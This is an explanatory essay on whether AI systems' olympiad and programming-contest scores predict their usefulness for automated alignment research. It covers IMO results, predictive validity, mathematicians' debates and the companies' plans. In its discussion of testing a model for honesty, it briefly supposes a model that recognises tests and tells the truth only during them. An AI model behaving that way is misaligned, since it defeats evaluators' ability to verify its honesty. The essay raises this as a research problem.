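# Does skill at competition problems predict usefulness for automated alignment research?

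## Competition problems, research problems and automated alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to find out whether they do. In automated alignment research, AI systems do a large share of that work, from proposing ideas to running and interpreting experiments. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems plan to rely on it.

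Those companies' systems also get full marks on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and beat the best human entrants at programming contests. How well success in competitions predicts readiness for research depends on what kinds of problem each involves, and on what it takes for one score to predict another.

### An olympiad paper

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students under twenty. According to its *What is IMO?*, more than 600 students from over 110 countries take part. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42, and roughly half the contestants receive a medal. Solutions have to be proofs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted before the 2025 contest that a correct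 number without a proof gets one point at most.

The first problem at the first IMO, in 1959, was to show that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. The trick is to notice that any number dividing both the top and the bottom must also divide 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4), which is 1, so they share no factor other than 1. Modern problems are much harder, but they also have a short statement and can be settled by an argument of a page or a few pages once somebody has found it.

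Much of the work happens before the contestants see the problems. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* (2025), each country except the host may propose up to six new problems, which it must submit with solutions. A committee draws up a shortlist, from which a jury of team leaders picks the six competition problems. The jury also approves the marking schemes in advance. During the first half hour, contestants can send the jury written questions about unclear problem statements, and the jury decides how to reply.

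A contestant therefore starts with useful information and with several decisions already made. Other people have chosen the question and solved it using only school mathematics, and the jury thinks a very strong student can do the same in a morning. So a contestant whose approach has grown to fifteen pages of algebra can be fairly sure that a better one exists. A problem's place on the paper is also a hint, since the organisers usually put the easiest problem of the day first and the hardest last. The contest sets a time limit and a marking scheme, so the contestant doesn't have to decide when to stop or what a good answer is worth.

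A competition problem is a short problem that someone else has set, with a known solution and an agreed way of marking it. Programming contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) also fit this description. In these contests, a computer marks each contestant's program by running it on test cases.

### Difficulty and well-posedness

Olympiad problems differ from research problems in at least two ways, and discussions of AI often run them together.

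One difference is that research problems can be harder than competition problems. The mathematician Emily Riehl, writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* (2025), observed that a problem at the frontier of mathematics can take nine years, while an olympiad takes nine hours. Epoch AI identifies three sources of difficulty in the harder olympiad problems: abstraction (deriving general truths about the subject), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (the number of steps in the solution). Research can require more of all three, as well as years of background reading.

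The other difference is well-posedness. A problem is well-posed if its statement specifies what would count as a solution, even if no one has found one. A problem that takes nine years to solve can be as well-posed as one that takes nine hours.

Goldbach's conjecture is a good example. In 1742 Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler with a suggestion that, in modern terms, amounts to this: every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. For more than 280 years nobody managed to prove or refute it. Yet Euler could have said on the day the letter arrived what would settle the question. Either someone produces a proof, or someone produces an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach could offer no guarantee that a proof existed, and he set no deadline, so the conjecture lacks most of what an olympiad jury supplies. It does not lack a clear statement. (AI systems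 settled several famous conjectures during 2026, so difficulty of this kind is no longer a reliable barrier to them.)

The question "is this model honest?", asked of an AI system that a company is about to release, looks simpler than Goldbach's conjecture, but it is less clear what would count as an answer. An honest system might be one that never asserts what it believes to be false, but that definition requires an account of what it means for a language model to believe something. Perhaps the system must also avoid misleading people with true statements. Perhaps it must be honest with everyone, or only with its users, and under pressure as well as in ordinary conversation. Researchers have no jury to clarify the question, whereas competition contestants can submit written questions to one in the first half hour. Evidence is also a problem, because a model that could recognise tests and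 told the truth only during them would produce the same test results as an honest one, and more results of the same sort would not tell the two apart.

Problems like this one are ill-defined because part of the work is deciding what to ask, or what would count as an answer. Researchers usually substitute a better-posed problem, such as measuring how often, over a fixed list of a thousand questions, the model tells a user something that contradicts what it wrote in its private reasoning. A competent programmer could do that in a day, but deciding whether the result bears on honesty takes judgement.

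An ill-defined problem need not be hard. "Are our customers happy?" is ill-defined, but a shopkeeper can often answer it well enough in an afternoon by talking to a few of them. The line between well-defined and ill-defined problems is also not sharp. Mathematicians argue about which definitions to adopt and which conjectures deserve attention, and most large research projects contain well-posed pieces. The distinction still matters for interpreting AI results, because "research-level" in a test's description nearly always refers to difficulty. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for the model Claude Opus 5 gives results on two such tests. RiemannBench consists of 25 problems by mathematics professors, graduate students and olympiad medallists with doctorates, each with a single closed-form answer that a program can check. ArXivMath takes its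 problems from the abstracts of recent papers, but its maintainers keep only the self-contained, verifiable ones, which removes whatever was ill-defined about the research.

### What alignment researchers do

Some alignment researchers design training methods to make models behave as intended. Others build tests for deception, study the computations inside a model to see what drives its behaviour, or work on how people could supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. They spend much of their day on tasks common to any computational science, such as writing code, watching training runs and working out why a result looks odd.

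Some tasks within this work are outcome-gradable, meaning that a fixed measure can score the result without expert judgement. Suppose a team has trained a model to lie on certain topics and recorded which statements are lies. It then asks for a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags the lies. The team can hold back a thousand statements, allow false alarms on 1% of the true ones, and count the lies the detector catches. It can then rank a detector that catches 90% above one that catches 70% without reading the code of either.

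Suppose next that the team runs its best detector on a new model that nobody has trained to lie, and the detector finds no lies. This would not prove that the model is honest, because lies that a model has picked up by itself may look quite different inside it from lies that researchers planted. Somebody has to consider how the detector works, what it might miss and whether another experiment would reveal what it missed. The team has no list of known lies to check the results against, so the task is not outcome-gradable. Instead, other experts usually check the team's argument by looking for flaws in it, and they may disagree.

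Researchers use the term research taste for the ability to pick questions and approaches that turn out to be worth the effort, before the results are in. An olympiad involves some taste, because a contestant with an hour left has to guess which of two approaches will work. But the problem-setters and the jury do the larger part, which is choosing the six questions, and medals reward contestants for solving them.

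### How AI systems do on competition problems

The record on competition problems is short and mostly recent. At the 2024 IMO, a Google system reached the silver-medal standard by solving four of the six problems over two to three days (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, 2026). At the 2025 IMO, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that the models publicly available at the time all scored below 40% on the same exam.

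A year later that gap had closed. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored a perfect 42 at the 2026 IMO. Huawei also announced a perfect score. The Standard counted seven perfect scores among the 666 human contestants, and the cutoff for a gold medal was 29. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 write four separate solutions to each of the six problems, without tools. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had chosen beforehand, and gave each the full seven points.

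AI has made similar progress in programming contests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's results at the IOI rose from the 49th percentile of contestants in 2024 to the 98th in 2025. At the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest for elite programmers, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. It solved two of the problems only after more than two hours of repeated attempts. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model that worked on the IOI under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the top human and 361.12 required for gold.

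Harder tests of well-posed problems stayed difficult for AI models a little longer. In June 2026 the best AI model solved six of the ten unseen research-level problems in a set named First Proof, and Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that top mathematicians still did better. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and the benchmark's maintainers declared the tier saturated.

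### What it takes for one score to predict another

In a hypothetical example, eight AI systems take an olympiad exam. Each later attempts the same 50 research tasks, and experts count how many it completes usefully.

| System | Olympiad score (out of 42) | Research tasks completed (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 16 | 8 |
| D | 22 | 18 |
| E | 34 | 30 |
| F | 36 | 24 |
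| G | 38 | 37 |
| H | 40 | 29 |

Predictive validity is how well a score on one measure forecasts a later outcome that people care about. The usual summary is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Write x for a system's olympiad score and y for its research result, with x̄ and ȳ for the averages. Then:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

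In the table, the averages are 25 and 20, and r is 1090 / √(1352 × 990), or about 0.94, which is very high. The olympiad scores would therefore help predict whether B or G would make the better research assistant.

The correlation doesn't show why the two columns go together. Perhaps practice at olympiad problems builds skills that research needs, or perhaps some developers spend more on training and their systems come out better at everything. Transfer is the degree to which getting better at one kind of task causes a person or system to get better at another. Olympiad scores can predict research results even when there is little transfer. The best straight line through the eight points forecasts about 32 completed tasks for a system that scores 40. If the developers of system D drilled it on olympiad problems until its score rose from 22 to 40, and its research result rose only from 18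 to 19, there would have been almost no transfer. The forecast of 32 would be badly wrong for D, even though the correlation among the original eight systems was real.

Developers do drill systems in this way. Ginsburg reports that a smaller Nemotron model initially scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems. It scored 291 after training on a collection of competition problems, and 468 when it also used a procedure to generate, test and refine many candidate solutions. OpenAI, however, has stressed that it did not train its systems specifically for each contest, according to The Decoder. The same score would be better evidence of general ability in a system trained OpenAI's way.

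Even if people with high olympiad scores tend to be inventive, the same scores might not indicate inventiveness in machines, because machines can earn the points differently. One of the problems that Google's AlphaProof solved in 2024 defeated nearly all the human contestants. According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof solved it by applying the given property over and over, in a long and tedious case-by-case analysis that no human would want to write. The proof was valid and earned seven points, but it was poor evidence of the insight that a human solution would have shown.

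Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when only cases with similar scores are compared. Cover the top half of the table and look at E, F, G and H alone. Their correlation is 10 / √(20 × 86), or about 0.24. The systems are the same as before. What has shrunk is the spread of their olympiad scores, from a standard deviation of 13 points to about 2.2, while the ups and downs in research results that olympiad scores never explained are still there. If the points lie around a straight line with even scatter, statisticians can work out the expected drop:

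r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r′ is the correlation in the narrower group, and u is the spread of scores in that group divided by the spread in the full group. When u is 0.17, the formula gives an r′ of about 0.44. With only four systems, chance can easily push the observed correlation down to 0.24. So a weak correlation among the very strong is poor evidence that the skill is irrelevant. This applies both to comparisons among a handful of leading AI models and to studies of olympiad medallists' careers, since every medallist is very good at olympiad problems.

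A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Suppose E, F, G and H all improve at olympiad problems until each scores 42, and nothing else in the table changes. The test can still tell A from G, and the correlation across all eight systems still rounds to 0.94, so that figure does not reveal the saturation. Among the top four, however, the correlation is undefined, because their olympiad scores are identical and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The best-fitting straight line now predicts 30 completed tasks for each of the four, but their actual results run from 24 to 37, so the test cannot help a laboratory choose among them for alignment research.

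The leading models were in a similar position by the autumn of 2026. In Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a ranking of models on informatics olympiad problems, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 100% on 29 October. They still differed by about a dollar in cost and seven minutes in running time per test. Repeating a saturated test does not help distinguish models, as the 24 correct solutions from Claude Opus 5 illustrate. A harder competition would spread the leaders out again, but only by their skill at competition problems. Olympiad scores already spread out E, F, G and H in the original table, and the one with the highest score came third of the four in research.

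## The case that competition skill carries over to research, and the case that it does not

Mathematicians argued about how olympiads relate to research long before any AI system took one, and both sides of that argument now come up in discussions of AI. In *Problem Solving and Research*, Khovanova and Stanley (2009) asked whether research differs from problem solving and answered "Yes and no". They pointed out that many mathematicians make a career of solving problems posed by other people. Yet as an undergraduate in Russia, Khovanova often heard that problem solving was child's play and that she would have to change her attitude to succeed in research.

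### Why the skill might carry over

People who expect competition skill to carry over to research think both draw on a common ability. They also argue that many steps in research resemble competition problems, and that a system trained to reason through hard problems learns methods it can use elsewhere.

Recruiters for AI safety once relied on the idea that competitions and research draw on a common ability. In June 2012 the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted a team to work out how to give an advanced AI goals that are good for humanity. In its plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, it sought people with maths skill "probably at the IMO medal-winning level", because the team would have to create a lot of new mathematics. The institute thought maths ability was harder to change than the other qualities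 it wanted, such as altruism and commitment to reducing AI risk, so it proposed to find people with mathematical talent first and then develop those other qualities in them.

Some readers were baffled, and one asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" Someone from the institute answered that they would like to hear of a stronger predictor of raw maths ability than olympiad results, the Putnam (a North American contest for undergraduates) or a perfect maths score at an early age on the SAT, the American university entrance test. Another reader suggested past achievement in original research, but few eighteen-year-olds have any, and those who do may owe much of it to an adviser. One commenter had heard of a programme in which the adviser planned the research in advance and led students through it like a series of guided exercises.

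The most careful defence of the criterion came from a medallist who had helped select students for SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented teenagers. The medallist granted that contests miss most people of comparable ability and that some medallists fall short of the level the institute had in mind, but said contests seemed to give "fewer false positives by far" than nearly any other outward sign of ability in people who have not yet started research.

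A reader of *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, a collection of quotations, made a similar argument. The reader wrote that competitions are quite different from research but are "amazingly good predictors" of it compared with anything else available at that age, just as pencil-and-paper intelligence tests predict car accidents and success as a comedian without testing driving or comedy. The collection's compiler replied that an experienced adviser, such as Michael Atiyah or William Thurston, could probably predict better after talking with the student for a few hours. Neither gave figures on olympiads.

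These claims are about prediction when little else is known. A laboratory can learn more about its model than a recruiter can about a teenager, because it can give the model a research task and look at the result right away. An olympiad score is most useful for predicting performance on research that is slow or hard to grade, and parts of alignment research are both.

The claim that research contains competition-like steps is easier to check. *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?* (Gowers, 2011) draws on Ramsey theory, which has supplied both competition and research problems. The best-known puzzle in Ramsey theory starts with six points and a red or blue line between every two of them. However the lines are coloured, some three of the points form a triangle of a single colour. Five lines leave each point, so at least three of them have the same colour, say red. If a red line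 joins any two of the points at the far ends of those three lines, it completes a red triangle. If not, those three points form a blue triangle.

The 1964 IMO had a version in which seventeen people write to one another about three topics, and the same move reduces it to the puzzle with six points. Paul Erdős and George Szekeres had used a related argument in 1935 to prove that 4ᵏ points are always enough to force a group of k points whose connecting lines all share a colour. The central step of their research would fit in an olympiad solution, but mathematicians then needed 88 years to replace the 4 with any smaller number. Gowers held that even in this area, competition problems and research differ in fundamental ways that are "not to do with subject matter". In a companion chapter, *How do Research Problems Compare with IMO Problems?*, Smirnov (2011) used problems about colourings and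 games on graphs to show both similarities and differences.

Whether an AI system's competition skill carries over to research depends a lot on how developers train it. Alexander Wei, who led the work on OpenAI's 2025 gold-medal model, wrote that the team achieved its result "not via narrow, task-specific methodology", as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reported. He credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and in letting the model compute for longer before it answers.

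Wei and his colleagues Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown gave more detail in a Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Brown had spent years working on programs that could play only poker or only the board game Diplomacy. For the olympiad, the team wanted techniques that OpenAI could use in other systems, and it had already used some of them. Olympiad proofs appealed to the team partly because they are hard to mark. An expert has to read a proof written in ordinary language, whereas much earlier reinforcement learning had relied on tasks with answers that a computer could check. Wei said that the first sign of success had been progress on hard-to-verify tasks. Research involves many such tasks, so this is the part of the argument for carry-over that is most relevant to alignment research.

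But a model that has practised mathematics under a general-purpose training method does not necessarily get better at chemistry or law, even though a company could apply the same method to those subjects. OpenAI did not release the technical details, so outsiders could not tell how much the model had practised olympiad-style proofs. If it had practised them a great deal, the medal is evidence that the method works on whatever subject the company applies it to. That would be valuable to know, but somebody would still have to find a way to train the model on alignment research.

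The bettor in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* went much further than OpenAI's team, and thought that nothing else fundamental would remain once AI could beat humans at maths. One reply objected that proving a major theorem unaided "requires quite different capabilities than winning an IMO".

### An olympiad coach's concession

*Against the "Research vs. Olympiads" Mantra* (Evan Chen, 2016) defends olympiads without claiming that they prepare people for research. Chen, who has coached the US team, was tired of people responding to a student's olympiad success by saying that olympiads are very different from research. "It's true," he wrote. "And I wish people would stop saying it." He compared the remark to telling a world-class ping-pong player that table tennis isn't tennis. She might be better than average at tennis, but there is no reason to expect her to be world-class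 at it, or to think less of her if she isn't. Chen blamed an accident of naming. Because research is called "math", "math contests" sound like a junior version of it.

Chen believes that contests build a problem-solving ability that is useful outside them. He also accepts that some of the training, such as learning the specialised inequalities of Muirhead and Schur, is probably useful only in contests. One of his readers added that contest practice brings diminishing returns beyond a certain level, and that a student would then gain more from doing something else.

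Many olympiad students go into mathematical research, but Chen suspects that a lot of them do so "just because the sign at the door said 'math'", without realising that they are entering an unrelated activity. If he is right, a large number of medallists among professional mathematicians would partly reflect medallists' career choices, and would be weaker evidence that their skill carries over to research.

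Chen, a coach, conceded in a later addition that both sides of the debate agree that contests and research are "not so correlated". But he formed this impression among people who are nearly all extremely good at olympiads, so range restriction may explain part of the weak correlation.

### Why the skill might not carry over

Critics of the comparison say that research depends on choosing questions, forming concepts and persisting without feedback, and that competitions test none of these.

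Choosing good questions is hard because bad ones are so easy to produce. Given a result about the number 3, anyone can ask whether it holds for every prime. Khovanova and Stanley see no good reason for "random generalizations of random problems", and they tell young mathematicians to ask how a problem would help advance mathematics. In a passage reproduced in the collection of quotations, Timothy Gowers says that solving notorious problems requires, among other things, picking problems that are likely to be fruitful and knowing when to give up a line of thought. He rates this strategic ability above mental speed, and thinks that "tortoises rather than hares" often make the most profound contributions.

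Some of the most valuable work in mathematics is not problem solving. Khovanova and Stanley mention new definitions, theories that explain why two distant results look alike, and good conjectures that their proposers have no hope of proving. Their examples are the Weil conjectures and the Langlands program, each of which gave other mathematicians decades of work. Alexander Grothendieck, who reshaped algebraic geometry in the twentieth century, recalled feeling oafish beside quicker contemporaries and quite unlike the students who win prestigious competitions. Thirty years later he judged that those contemporaries had done beautiful things "in a context that was already set out before them".

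As for persistence, Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, told contestants at the 2001 IMO that they were moving from a sprint to a marathon. He said that creating new mathematics was also a different occupation "because you don't know for sure what you are trying to prove", or whether it is true. A month without progress might mean that the researcher is close to a proof or that none exists. Wiles has since said that some bright doctoral students "can't cope with being stuck", according to the Science Museum's *Sir Andrew Wiles on the struggle beauty rapture of mathematics*.

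Examiners can't fix this by setting better papers. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy attacked the Tripos, Cambridge's mathematics examination, he argued that the only test of originality in mathematics is original work, which a student cannot do in an exam hall. Examiners who try to test for originality anyway end up setting tricks, and teachers drill students in them. His reasoning also applies to olympiads.

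Even if all of this is right, competition scores could still predict research success, because a test can predict things it doesn't contain, as in the example of the comedians. Thurston and Grothendieck, whom the critics cite, partly concede this. Thurston compared contests to spelling bees. He said a state champion may lack the talent to become a good writer, but there is "some connection between good spelling and good writing". Grothendieck complained that most of his quicker contemporaries had not left a very profound imprint on mathematics, but he wrote that they had become distinguished mathematicians, which would be enough for most people hiring a research team.

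The audience for these mathematicians' remarks also matters. Wiles was speaking to teenagers who had just finished a contest, and Thurston worried about students who give up on mathematics because they aren't quick. The reader who called contests amazingly good predictors pointed out that speeches meant to encourage low scorers and get high scorers to study will not be optimised for accuracy.

Medallists' doubts deserve attention because medallists have tried both competitions and research. Terence Tao won an IMO gold medal at thirteen and later a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In his MasterClass course, he describes competitions as "almost like sports" and quite different from research. Riehl, writing in Scientific American, quotes Kevin Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge with a gold medal and was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there".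 In the hiring debate of 2012, another gold medallist doubted that their medal was still a good predictor after twenty years of hardly using their maths.

None of the three quite says that competition skill fails to carry over to research. Tao describes what the two activities feel like, and the anonymous medallist had not been using the skill. Buzzard lacked years of advanced study, which he then did, and he became a professor at Imperial College London. Language models don't share that handicap because, as Epoch AI noted, they have read nearly everything.

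People also doubted early on that mathematical talent was the right thing to look for in alignment researchers. In an October 2013 meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that technical work attracted "higher-g thinkers" (g is psychologists' symbol for general intelligence). Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought this was oversimplified, since people have different relevant skills and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for this work. A reader of the 2012 hiring plan said the institute seemed to want one philosophically minded researcher among a group of mathematicians, and asked how the others would catch that person's mistakes. That worry still applies to any question that is as much about what honesty means as about how to measure it.

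The length of research problems, which is part of the critics' case, is no longer a good reason to expect AI systems to fail at them. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Wei estimated that an olympiad problem takes a brilliant student an hour and a half, and that research mathematics takes the same person, grown up, about 1,500 hours. But in May 2026, Gowers reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model had produced "a piece of PhD-level research in an hour or so", with no substantial mathematical input from him.

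The argument from novelty has held up better. In an August 2026 post, Gowers examined which kinds of mathematics AI does well. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* uses his post to explain how finding a counterexample differs from proving a theorem. A system can refute a general claim by guessing until it finds one object for which the claim fails. Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive and added that the models also find proofs of difficult statements. Finding a counterexample and proving a stated theorem both start from a question that somebody has already made precise.

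A model working without feedback won't get discouraged after a month without progress, but it needs some way to tell whether its work is any good. Brown said professors had complained that earlier models gave convincing but wrong answers to questions the models couldn't solve. OpenAI's model used a great deal of computing on the one 2025 olympiad problem it couldn't solve, then reported that it had no answer. Hsu found this a little disappointing, but a researcher would much rather be told this than be given a false proof.

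### What the 2025 problems required

A gold medal would be better evidence that competition skill carries over to research if the problems had required the kind of thinking that critics value. Before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI called medals a "fickle metric" for AI because the cutoff depends on what human contestants find hard. Epoch was more interested in creative problem-solving, which would help show how far AI systems can go beyond their training examples, and therefore whether to expect AI-driven breakthroughs in other fields. It gave a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are usually the hardest.

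The models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved problem 3, but that year's problem 3 was unusually easy. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) assessed the exam using Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, on which 5 is very easy for an olympiad and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Rating | What it asks of a person | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One insight | Got around the geometry with a lot of algebra |
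| 2 | 20 | A long geometrical grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | 25 | The obvious approach | Took the same approach |
| 4 | 15 | Working through many cases | Took the same approach |
| 5 | 15 | The obvious approach | Took the same approach |
| 6 | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Failed to find the right answer |

Problem 3 shows what "obvious" means here. It considers functions f from positive integers to positive integers such that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b, and asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for all such f and all n. A natural first step is to set b = a. Then f(a) divides aᵃ − f(a)^f(a), and since it divides the second term, it must also divide aᵃ. Trying primes next shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case every value of f is a power of 2, and a little more work gives c = 4. A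 contestant who keeps substituting obvious values will more or less arrive at the proof, and the models' solutions took this approach.

The models had more trouble with the problem that was easiest for people. Problem 1 asks about n lines that together pass through every point of a triangular array. Someone who draws the picture can see that, when n is at least 4, one of the lines has to run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves the same problem with n reduced by one, so it is enough to study n = 3. Chen's solution makes this reduction in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch suspected that they lacked the spatial intuition to see it directly.

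Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The naive guess is 4,048, but one arrangement needs only 2,112. Finding that arrangement is hard, and proving that no arrangement uses fewer tiles is harder. No language model found the correct number. Wei told Sequoia Capital that hard problems of this type often need "leaps of insight", whereas the models were better at long series of small steps.

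Epoch concluded that the 2025 IMO was uninformative largely because of bad luck. Google had announced in May 2025 that a model had solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty from a US national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Five of the 2025 problems were easier than both, with ratings of 25 or below, and the sixth was far harder than anything an AI system had solved. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated that low. Epoch could therefore conclude only that the ability of AI systems lay somewhere between medium and brutal problems, which added little to what it already believed.

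It did find progress in reliability. The models could submit only one solution to each problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. No program can check ordinary written proofs, though experts can recognize a valid one, so the result supports what OpenAI's team said about hard-to-verify tasks, at least where the reasoning is moderately difficult.

The perfect scores of 2026 show that AI systems have since got past the limit that problem 6 exposed. Epoch's practice of reading the solutions is still useful, because some of the proofs behind a perfect score could be like AlphaProof's long case analysis of 2024. *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* gives another reason for caution. Vatter, a mathematics professor, found that models could solve some problems that take people years of study to approach, yet often stumbled on basic logic, a pattern "completely unlike" anything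 in students. We can infer a lot about a student from an olympiad medal, partly because students who can solve very hard problems can nearly always solve easy ones too.

### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful, looked for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano set out the terms of a bet early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance that an AI would win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

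Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) might rise from 25% to 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI surpasses people very quickly, might rise from 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet "doesn't bear that much on deep facts about intelligence" and mostly tested his intuitions about a field he had never worked in.

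He calculated the credit each would earn in bits, where one bit means having given the actual outcome twice the probability the other person did. Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, for a gold medal, and Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, for no gold. They would have needed many such bets to learn much about whose picture of AI was better.

Yudkowsky's comment explained how he and Christiano had ended up with this bet, but not what a gold medal would show. He had first named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. After the 2025 results, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. By then, one reader had lost track of the underlying disagreement.

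Neither of them tied the bet to alignment research, but their discussion includes a useful warning against interpreting machines' olympiad scores as we would people's. Christiano wrote that among people, solving the hardest problems is closely linked to winning gold, but that for machines the link "looks quite noisy". A former silver medallist who had served on the jury of another olympiad gave the example of a purpose-built program that might score 35 on the 2015 paper without being anywhere near able to solve problem 6, which was in combinatorics. In 2025 the leading models scored 35 and failed to solve problem 6, which was again in combinatorics, although OpenAI's was a general-purpose model.

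### Questions that could settle the disagreement

Several parts of this dispute can be measured. If the same ability helps people in both competitions and research, medallists with higher scores should on average do better research later, even after accounting for who chose a research career. If the critics are right, an employer should learn almost nothing new from the contest score of someone who already has a few years of research to show.

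One way to test whether competition skill carries over to research in AI systems would be to train a model further on competition problems, change nothing else, and see whether its research improves. People who believe in carry-over should expect a noticeable improvement, while critics should expect little change beyond a higher olympiad score. This would be better evidence than a correlation between competition scores and research results, which would not settle whether the skill transfers.

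The two sides also disagree about whether models that are better at solving problems have better research taste. Someone could test this by asking several models to propose research questions on a topic, then having experts rate the questions without knowing which model wrote them, to see whether the stronger solvers get higher ratings.

Finally, it matters what kinds of mistakes AI systems make when they attempt a whole alignment project. A system might write faulty code or draw a conclusion that contradicts its data, or it might run every experiment correctly but measure something that has no bearing on whether the model is safe. Both sides can expect faulty code to become rarer as competition scores rise, but they disagree about whether systems will also get better at deciding what to measure.

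## Plans to have AI do alignment research, and the skills they call for

A third, more modest view is that skill at competition problems predicts how useful an AI system will be for the outcome-gradable part of alignment research (the tasks that a fixed measure can score), and that this part may be enough to start with. People could keep choosing the questions while AI systems do the outcome-gradable work, and some of the results might later help people automate the rest.

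How much competition skill matters to the companies' plans depends on how they divide research between people and machines. The plans don't cite olympiad scores as evidence. In the earlier example of a lie detector, somebody has to choose the problem, design the measure, build and test detectors, and judge whether the best one is good enough to rely on. Building and testing detectors is the step most like a competition. The other steps need research taste. An AI system that does any of them also has to be trustworthy, meaning that it tries to do what its users want even where they can't check.

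### Leike's minimal product and Superalignment

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just capable and well-behaved enough to speed up alignment research. People would then use it to help align more capable successors, instead of trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He called the system a minimal viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel.

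Leike expected people to find it easier to recognise a good alignment idea than to think of one. He gave the same reason for optimism in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, though others dispute whether it holds for alignment research. If he was right, the system would not need good taste, because a person with good taste could reliably pick out the one good idea in a hundred. The system would also need less trust than most AI products, since Leike thought it could do useful research without access to the open internet.

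OpenAI adopted a larger version of the idea in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Leike explained in the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) that the team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It would first build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher at roughly human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. A human-level researcher has to choose problems and judge results as well as run experiments, so the plan required all of these skills.

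The programme lasted less than a year. OpenAI had publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing resources, but Leike accused OpenAI of not giving his team the computing power it needed, according to a 2024 TIME profile that Longterm Wiki reproduces. He left for Anthropic, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. The plan's end is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but very little evidence about whether an AI system could have done the research.

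### Anthropic hands over the well-specified problems

At Anthropic, Leike and his colleagues took up a narrower plan. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues argued that alignment has far more promising research directions than researchers, and that working on well-specified problems takes researchers away from vaguer, riskier projects, which need human judgement most. They therefore want AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) to take over the well-specified problems.

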